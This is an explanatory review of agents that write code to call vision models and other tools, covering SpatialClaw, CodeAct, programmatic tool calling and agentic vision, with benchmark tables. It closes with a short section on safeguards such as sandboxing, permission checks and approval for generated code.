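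Suppose someone asks how far a lamp is from a door in a video. The first cell might mark the lamp's pixels and display them. If the marked area is the lamp's reflection in a mirror, the model can try another frame. A later cell can combine the correct pixels with the 3D reconstruction and calculate the distance. All the variables stay in memory, so the model doesn't have to run the reconstruction again.

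SpatialClaw also labels every result that belongs to a video frame with that frame's number. If the code combines a mask from frame 10 with 3D points from frame 12, the interpreter stops with an error instead of returning a plausible but wrong distance.

### One model, three ways to use tools

Cho and colleagues compared SpatialClaw with single-pass code and with structured tool calls. With structured tool calls, the model worked in steps, but each step was one JSON request for one tool. The arguments had to be fixed values or the names of earlier results, so the model couldn't write its own calculations. All three methods used the same tools and Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model from 2026.

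| Benchmark | No tools | Single-pass code | Structured tool calls | SpatialClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 benchmarks | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| MindCube (several views of a room) | 57.5 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| MMSI (several images) | 37.9 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| SPBench (mainly single images) | 55.1 | 58.2 | 60.5 | 68.4 |
| Omni3D-Bench (single images) | 51.7 | 48.2 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
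| VSI-Bench-U (videos of rooms) | 48.0 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 48.5 |
| CV-Bench (videos) | 69.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| BLINK (varied visual tasks) | 75.7 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 73.4 |

In their own table, Cho and colleagues report higher scores for structured tool calls than for SpatialClaw on four of the 20 benchmarks (the last four in the table above), although they write that SpatialClaw beat the other two interfaces on all of them. On BLINK, the model did best without any tools. The four leads over SpatialClaw are small, at 0.5 to 1.6 points, and with at most 1,000 questions per benchmark they could be chance, as could several of SpatialClaw's narrow wins. SpatialClaw's average lead is more convincing, and much of it comes from questions about several views, where the program has to relate positions in one picture to positions in another.

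Single-pass code helped surprisingly little. It scored below the model without tools on seven benchmarks and the same on two. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because Cho and colleagues switched off the planner for single-pass code. Some of SpatialClaw's 4.7-point lead over it may therefore come from planning rather than from seeing intermediate results. Structured tool calls had the planner, so SpatialClaw's 3.2-point lead over them is better evidence for the benefit of writing code.

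To find out what the code contributed, Cho and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two attempts at each question that SpatialClaw had answered correctly and structured tool calls had not. Gemini attributed more than half of these cases to combining several tool calls in one piece of code, and 19.5% to loops and conditions. In 28.3%, the interface seemed to make no difference. These classifications come from one model, and the analysis left out questions that only structured calls answered correctly.

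### Larger models gained less

SpatialClaw improved the average score of all six models that Cho and colleagues tested, but not by the same amount:

| Model | Parameters | No tools | SpatialClaw | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 57.3 | 60.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | 53.7 | 56.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.6 | 35 billion | 52.6 | 57.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 6.5 |

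The largest model scored lower with SpatialClaw on at least six of the benchmarks, including SpatialTree, a general test of spatial abilities, where it lost 5.1 points. This fits the earlier finding that programs add less when the vision model is stronger. But size may not be the reason, because the two largest models are also from an older generation than the Qwen3.6 models. The gains can still be useful, since the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with SpatialClaw beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 without tools.

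### How much the interface adds by itself

Cho and colleagues conclude that the interface is the main reason for SpatialClaw's performance, ahead of the model and the tools. An experiment of their own suggests otherwise. They removed parts of the system and tested it on 15 benchmarks with a smaller Gemma 4 model:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full SpatialClaw | 56.9 |
| Without the simple functions for geometry, drawing and so on | 56.4 |
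| Without SAM3 and Depth Anything 3 | 51.4 |
| Model without any tools | 48.7 |

Removing the simple functions made almost no difference, because the model could write that code itself. Removing the two expert models lowered the score by 5.5 points. With only the interpreter and the simple functions, the model scored 2.7 points higher than it did alone, so about two-thirds of the total 8.2-point gain depended on the expert models. The interface may make those models more useful, as the comparison with structured tool calls suggests, but it can't replace them.

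*DeSpatial* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much better measurements could help. Liu and colleagues gave an agent the true 3D box around every object in videos of rooms. The agent used a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and ordinary structured tool calls. It scored 98.2% on 4,030 questions about counts, sizes, distances and directions. When vision models estimated the boxes instead, its score fell steeply, for example from 99.4% to 49.7% on questions about object size. The 98.2% is somewhat inflated, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the true boxes match the annotations behind the benchmark's answers. But it shows that choosing and combining the tools wasn't the hard part of these questions.

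The tools often fail by contradicting each other. SAM3 may mark a whole chair, including the gaps in its back, while the depth model correctly measures the distance to the floor visible through those gaps. The 3D version of the chair then includes pieces of floor, which makes its measured size far too large. If two video frames show opposite ends of a long table, the system may count two tables. Later calculations can't detect either mistake.

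Liu and colleagues' system, DeSpatial, tries to fix such contradictions before the agent starts reasoning. It discards 3D points that lie apart from the main body of an object. It also merges detections from different frames if they overlap in space, but never merges two objects that it detected separately in the same frame. On a sample of 504 questions, cleaning up the individual frames raised the score by 11.3 points. That is more than three times the difference between structured tool calls and SpatialClaw's code, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tests.

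### Older systems with a newer model

Cho and colleagues ran the original code of two earlier systems, VADAR and pySpatial, with a stronger language model, Gemma 4 31B. Both systems mostly did worse than Gemma 4 without tools.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4, no tools | VADAR | pySpatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA (questions for robots) | 58.3 | 33.3 | 50.8 |
| Omni3D-Bench | 51.7 | 44.6 | 50.6 |
| OmniSpatial | 57.3 | 42.4 | 58.0 |
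| SPBench | 55.1 | 41.6 | 53.5 |
| MindCube | 57.5 | – | 67.1 |
| Average of 20 benchmarks | 53.4 | – | 47.8 |

VADAR accepts only single images, and it scored lower than the model alone on all four benchmarks it could run. pySpatial scored higher than the model alone on four of the 20 benchmarks. Its largest gain by far was on MindCube, the multi-view benchmark it was mainly built for.

pySpatial and VADAR each bring their own tools, so this doesn't prove that single-pass code is useless. With SpatialClaw's newer tools, single-pass code scored 55.2, slightly above the model alone. More likely, pySpatial's few camera functions are a poor fit for most of these questions, and VADAR's programs often replace a good direct answer with one based on faulty measurements. In 2025, VADAR was only 2.5 points behind GPT-4o on Omni3D-Bench. With Gemma 4 it was 7.1 points behind, because the model had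 become better at answering directly and the programs had not improved as much.

### Models that misread their tools

Systems such as SpatialClaw and pySpatial return pictures to the model, which helps only if the model can read them. Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, tested this with depth maps, images whose brightness or color represents distance. They had GPT-5 Mini read a depth map and write down the depth range in each cell of a grid. It got the order from near to far roughly right with a 3 by 3 grid, but with finer grids its order was almost unrelated to the true one.

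GPT-5 Mini did no better with lines that connected matching points in two photographs. It was supposed to follow the lines and write down where each one ended, but it often copied the coordinates of the starting point instead.

Janjua and colleagues therefore convert tool results into text they call a perception program, which is a structured list rather than code that runs. For a depth map, it lists each grid cell's location and depth range and shows which of two neighboring cells is in front. The next table compares three conditions on tasks from BLINK, including a harder version of its depth task.

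| Model and task | Picture only | With the tool's output as an image | With the output as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, relative depth | 52.4% | 65.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, multi-view reasoning | 41.4% | 45.1% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, jigsaw | 76.0% | 66.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, relative depth | 57.8% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, multi-view reasoning | 48.1% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
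| Gemini 2.5 Pro, jigsaw | 78.0% | 88.0% | 96.7% |

Showing the models the tool's output as an image sometimes made them worse, while giving it as text helped in every case here. But not all of these gains came from text being easier for the models to read. In the jigsaw task, the model has to choose which of two pieces completes a picture. The image version showed the picture with each piece in place, while the text version listed scores for how well the edges matched, so the model could pick the piece with the higher scores. The depth results are a fairer test because both versions come from the same depth map. Janjua and colleagues also chose six tasks that had a suitable tool, and matched each task with its tool in advance.

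ViperGPT avoids this problem because its programs receive depths and positions as numbers and compare them in Python. SpatialClaw can use either numbers or visual impressions, and its prompt tells the model to print numbers, to prefer measurements for questions about geometry, and to check an answer in at least two ways. Even so, Cho and colleagues found that the model often made mistakes with coordinates, distances and angles when the underlying measurements were sound.

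### Answering from a scene written as code

The programs so far describe how to answer a question, but a program can also describe the scene. In *VIDEOCOS*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent turn each video into a program for Blender, a 3D graphics package. The program recreated the room with its objects, their positions and the path of the camera. A second model then answered questions by querying this scene, without access to the video.

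| Model that answers | Source | Counting | Sizes and distances | Viewpoint | Order of appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Video | 59.6 | 60.2 | 63.2 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Scene as code | 53.7 | 61.1 | 80.7 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Video | 49.4 | 50.3 | 40.6 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Scene as code | 54.0 | 58.1 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Video | 51.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 74.5 |
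| Qwen3.8-27B | Scene as code | 54.1 | 56.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 |

The scene helped all three models with questions about viewpoint, such as whether a stool is to the left or right of the sofa as seen from the television. It made all three worse at saying which objects appeared first in the video. The video shows that order directly, while working it out from the scene depends on both the camera's path and the objects' positions, and errors in either can change the order. A practical system could use the scene for some questions and the video for others, but Yu and colleagues kept them apart to measure what the scene alone contributes.

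Part of the gain may come from the agent that wrote the scenes. It ran on GPT-6.1 Terra and used several expert models, so GPT-5.6 Luna was working from another model's interpretation of the video.

The same scenes can produce new videos. Code kept the room consistent even when the virtual camera turned by 128 degrees, which video generation models couldn't do. It also gave precise control over where solid objects moved. The results looked less realistic, especially the hands and liquids.

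### Coding agents against video generators

Some researchers have proposed video generation models as visual reasoners. The model receives a picture of a puzzle and an instruction, and generates a video of the puzzle being solved. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 500 tasks to coding agents, which had to write a program that draws the video. The agents could not use any image or video generator, and had one attempt and 30 minutes per task. The benchmark's own software scored each video from 0 to 1 against the known solution.

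| System | Overall | Perception | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 0.923 | 0.942 | 0.908 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 0.894 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.893 | 0.960 | 0.884 |
| Best video model | 0.670 | 0.488 | 0.840 |
| GLM-5, best open model as a coding agent | 0.572 | 0.723 | 0.546 |

The three leading agents clearly outscored the best video model, even though that model had trained on the same types of task with the benchmark's scoring software as its reward. The next-best video model scored 0.562, slightly below GLM-5. Weaker models often produced no video. Some never called a tool, and others wrote a program but didn't run it.

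The tasks suit code unusually well because they are computer-generated, and for most of them the picture and instruction determine a single correct result. Luo and colleagues warn that the agents' large lead in perception is inflated, because those tasks mostly involve locating and measuring objects that a few lines of code can pick out exactly by color or shape. The same code would do much worse on a photograph of a cluttered room. The agents' lead was smallest in transformation, where objects change over time. Video models may learn such changes more naturally from their training data.

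The agents' programs also differ in how much of the solution they contain. Some analyze the picture when they run and could solve another puzzle of the same type. Others only use fixed values to draw an answer that the agent found while working on the task. Both kinds scored about equally well. A program of the second kind shows the agent's answer but, unlike a ViperGPT program, not how the agent got it.

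## Code that calls databases and services in current agents

A generated program can call databases and online services the same way it calls vision models. An office agent, for example, may have to search customer records, read a spreadsheet and send a message. Such agents mostly use structured tool calls, but since 2024 researchers and AI companies have also tried having the model write code that makes the calls.

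### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, the agent whose approach SpatialClaw later applied to spatial questions. CodeAct writes every action as Python code. An interpreter runs the code and returns the output or error message, and the model then writes the next action. Wang and colleagues expected code to work well because language models train on large amounts of it and because one action can loop over many tool calls. The model can also use thousands of existing Python packages as tools.

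Wang and colleagues tested these two expectations separately on 17 models. In the first test, each task needed only one tool call, so loops and variables were no help. Python was the best format for eight of the models. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 did better with JSON (82.7%) than with Python (76.7%), and the researchers suspect that companies had trained their models specifically on JSON calls.

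The second test had 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that usually needed several calls to several tools. The models had up to ten turns per task.

| Model | Solved with Python | Solved with JSON | Solved with a fixed text format | Average turns, Python | Average turns, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 56.1% | 45.1% | 6.6 | 7.6 |
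| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Claude Instant | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Lemur-70B | 13.4% | 15.9% | 12.2% | 9.1 | 9.3 |

Python was best, or tied for best, with 12 of the 17 models. The stronger models gained the most, while Claude Instant and Lemur-70B did better with JSON. GPT-4 had done better with JSON on single calls, so Python's lead of about 20 points with that model must come mainly from combining calls.

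The average number of turns slightly exaggerates the savings. Failed tasks always used all ten turns, so a format that solves more tasks gets a lower average even if it solves each one no faster. On solved tasks alone, the November version of GPT-4 still took clearly fewer turns with Python (about 4.0 per task) than with JSON (about 5.4).

### How programmatic tool calling works

AI companies now offer a version of this approach called programmatic tool calling. With structured calls, every result passes through the model, which became a bigger problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024 for connecting agents to outside systems. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. The model has to read the transcript and then write it out again in its next request. For a two-hour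 meeting, that can add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying errors. A script can instead store the transcript in a variable and pass it on, as a ViperGPT program passes an image patch from one tool to another.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes these steps:

1. The developer marks the tools that code may call.
2. Claude writes a Python script, which runs in an isolated container.
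3. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses. The developer's software runs the tool and returns the result.
4. The script continues with that result, which Claude does not receive.
5. When the script ends, Claude receives only its final output, such as the lines it printed.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar service that uses JavaScript. Variables don't carry over from one program to the next, so the service resembles ViperGPT's single-pass code more than a persistent interpreter. The model can still write another program after reading the first one's output.

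Keeping data away from the model also helps with privacy. Anthropic describes software that replaces email addresses with placeholders before they reach the model, and restores the real addresses when a script passes them to another tool. However, the model can't detect anything odd in data it never receives.

### Finding employees who went over budget

Navid (2025), in *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, ran the same task both ways with a Claude model and mock company data. The task was to find which of eight engineers had exceeded their travel budget for the quarter. The standard budget was $5,000, but some employees might have a different one. Only approved travel expenses counted, but the records also included other categories, such as software and meals.

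With separate calls, Claude took four turns:

1. It requested the list of engineers.
2. It requested all eight sets of expense records at once.
3. It read the records and requested the individual budgets of six engineers.
4. It wrote out the sums and answered.

The expense records came to about 49,000 tokens. Claude processed them twice, in the third and fourth turns, because each request includes the whole conversation so far.

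With programmatic tool calling, Claude first wrote a script that worked roughly like this:

```python
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    total = 0
    for item in get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3"):
        if item["category"] == "travel" and item["status"] == "approved":
            total += item["amount"]
    if total > 5000:
        print(person["name"], total)
```

The script printed three names and totals. Claude then wrote a second script to check those three people's budgets, and answered in its third turn.

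| | Separate calls | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model turns | 4 | 3 |
| Tool calls | 15 | 12 |
| Tokens | 110,473 | 15,919 |
| Time | 35.4 seconds | 34.9 seconds |
| Alice Chen's travel expenses | $6,753.62 | $9,177.88 |

Navid counts four requests for the code version, but one of them only delivered tool results to the waiting script and used no model tokens.

Both runs produced the same three names but different totals for Alice Chen's spending. In the first run, Claude listed ten of her expenses and added them correctly, but it had evidently left out others worth $2,424.26. A calculator would not have helped, because the mistake was in selecting the records. The script checked every record by the same rule.

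In this single run, code used 86% fewer tokens but took almost as long. Anthropic's documentation compares a script with 20 separate model turns, one for each of 20 employees. But Claude can request many records in one turn, as it did here, so code can save far fewer turns than there are tool calls.

The script must also apply the right rule. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* prints a script for a larger version of the task, with 20 people and more than 2,000 expenses. That script adds up each person's expenses and compares the total with the travel limit, without checking the category. On Navid's data, it would count software and office supplies as travel.

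Claude also writes the script before seeing any records, much as Codex wrote ViperGPT's programs without seeing the image. Navid's tool descriptions therefore state exactly what each tool returns, with an example. For the same reason, OpenAI recommends direct calls when the developer doesn't know what form a result will take.

### When code saves tokens

Anthropic's own measurements show that the benefit depends on the task:

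| Task | Effect of programmatic tool calling |
|---|---|
| Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens |
| Two benchmarks of web research | 11% better performance, 24% fewer input tokens |
| Project management with 75 tools | 38% fewer input tokens, same accuracy |
| τ²-bench, with airline, retail and telecom tasks | Same score, 8% higher cost |

On τ²-bench, the agent makes only one or two calls per turn, one after the other. If the model has to read each result before choosing the next call, a script can't reduce the number of turns, and writing and running it adds overhead.

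Anthropic lists search among the best uses of code, while OpenAI recommends direct calls for searches in which each result should influence the next step. Both can be right, because code can discard irrelevant results efficiently, but deciding what to search for next often requires the model to read what it has found.

### Code against JSON on fourteen models

A more independent test comes from Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. They gave 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark of tool calls, and had them answer once with JSON calls and once with a Python script. These are some of the results:

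| Model | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| Average of all 14 | 78.6% | 77.0% |

Code did at least as well as JSON with 11 models, but its average was lower because the other three did badly with it. Without those three, code averages 82.3% and JSON 78.0%. The three models often wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed an actual line break, so Python rejected any script longer than one line. The models had to put the whole script inside a shell command, which probably made this mistake more likely. A service that accepts code directly might avoid it.

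Patel and colleagues conclude that newer generations of models handle code better. Their results broadly support this, but GPT-5.4 mini made the mistake and the older, smaller GPT-5 nano didn't.

They also ran smaller tests of particular kinds of task. On tasks with 7 to 48 independent calls, code did at least as well as JSON for 13 of the 14 models. Claude Sonnet 5 could make 70 JSON calls at once without an error, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. It still scored 100% with code, which can make any number of calls in a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls in either format. Code used fewer tokens than JSON only above about 26 calls, because its instructions are longer.

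In chains of 2 to 20 calls, where one call depends on another, code did better than JSON with six models and worse with seven. Patel and colleagues write that code matched or beat JSON for all five Claude models in every additional test, but in their own results Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% with JSON to 73.1% with code on these chains. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2%.

These tests leave out code's main advantage, which is passing one tool's result to another, because the tools were stand-ins that returned only the inputs they received. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The circle tool didn't return a circumference, so the script calculated it with Python's `math` library. The benchmark therefore measures whether models can write correct calls as code, but not whether code helps them finish a job. SpatialClaw's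 lead over structured calls is more relevant to that question because its tests used real vision tools.

The software around the model can matter as much as the format. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared agents using MCP tools with agents typing shell commands on one software task. With MCP, the median input token count was 43% lower in Claude Code but 16 times higher in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each figure comes from only two to four completed runs, and the paper concludes that it can't detect an effect of the interface in either direction.

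### The cost of long tool lists

An agent connected to several services may have hundreds of tools, and their descriptions can fill much of the model's context window. In an example from Anthropic, the descriptions of 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. Anthropic has seen tool descriptions take up 134,000 tokens. Long lists also make mistakes more likely, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

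A model that calls tools by writing code still needs to know what the functions do. A search tool can find the descriptions when the model needs them, so they don't all have to be loaded at the start. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the starting text from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. On internal tests with large tool collections, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less because it already handled long lists better.

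Another solution is to store each tool's description in a file. The model lists the folders, then opens only the files it needs. Anthropic gives an example in which this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, but reports no accuracy. Patel and colleagues tested a file-based version, and its accuracy fell by an average of 32 points when they increased the number of tools to 128. They built this version only for comparison, so other designs may work better, but the result suggests models can have trouble finding the right file.

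With all 128 tool descriptions in the prompt, JSON's average accuracy fell by 2.3 points to 81.3%, while code's rose by 5.5 points to 78.1%. Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that code works well with long tool lists. But code started much lower and still scored below JSON. With only 31 tasks per condition, neither change is very reliable.

Descriptions also don't always show how to use a tool. A description may require a date without specifying whether to write it as "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic lets developers add sample calls, which raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90% in its internal tests.

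### When the programmer can see the picture

ViperGPT needed expert models partly because Codex could not take in images. General models now can take in images, and some also write code to examine a picture more closely. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Thinking with images* introduced o3 and o4-mini. These models could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning about it, without separate vision models. OpenAI reported a score of 95.7% on the visual search benchmark V*. It has since removed both models from ChatGPT.

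*Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes how Google's model makes a plan, runs Python code that changes or measures a picture, and looks at the result before continuing. Google reports improvements of 5% to 10% on most vision benchmarks. At release, the model could zoom in without being prompted, but users had to prompt it to rotate a picture or do calculations. Google's *Agentic vision* describes similar uses for the company's robotics models, such as reading instruments and measuring liquids.

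In the notation for ViperGPT, the program generator now receives the image x as well as the question q:

z = π(q, x)

The model can therefore count the skiers before it writes a program about their jackets, instead of assuming that there are two.

In *Beyond NL2Code*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish programs whose result is the answer, as in ViperGPT, from programs that produce a new picture for the model to interpret. When Gemini crops a picture, the answer still depends on how well the model reads the crop. OpenAI lists misreadings among o3's limitations, along with unnecessary steps and different results on repeated attempts.

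In one of Google's examples, Gemini counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a numbered box around each one. Doshi presents this as a way to avoid counting errors. It may help, because the model can check the boxes against the picture. But the model also places the boxes, so it can miss a finger, as ViperGPT's detector can miss a muffin.

Models that can see may still benefit from calling other vision models. In a paper on a system called VHarness, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents five visual tools, all run by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three of them resemble ViperGPT's: `grep` finds an object, `inspect` describes details, and `align` checks whether a description is true. The other two describe a picture's overall structure and list the differences between two pictures. The agents had to write code that reproduced 100 complicated web pages from screenshots. This table shows how well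 the outlines in the results matched the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Coding agent | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| GLM-5.2, which can't take in images | – | 0.59 |

All four agents with vision improved, and they also did better at reproducing drawings and 3D objects. GLM-5.2, which Yang and colleagues tested on only 50 of the pages, did about as well with the tools as GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement may come from extra revision rather than better vision, because the agents could revise their code any number of times and the tools helped them decide when to stop.

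### Safeguards for running generated code

Generated code can do damage through a simple mistake or because someone has tampered with the data it reads, so companies combine several safeguards. The most basic is to run the code in an isolated environment. Anthropic runs scripts in a container, while OpenAI's programs have no direct network access and can't install packages or start other programs. But isolation doesn't limit what a script does through its tools, so a faulty loop could still delete a thousand customer records. Developers also need to restrict which tools a script can call and check its permissions on every call. OpenAI recommends using direct tool calls by default for actions that change data or need approval, and requiring approval for any high-impact action. Static checks, such as the one Cho and colleagues built into SpatialClaw, examine code before it runs. *Beyond Plain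 MCP* (2026) proposes checking scripts against the tools' definitions to catch calls to functions that don't exist, but leaves this for future work. Such a check would still miss a real function used for the wrong purpose. Tool results from outside sources may also contain commands, so Anthropic warns developers to validate them if anything might run them as code. It recommends monitoring and limits on computing resources as well, and acknowledges that direct tool calls avoid much of this work.
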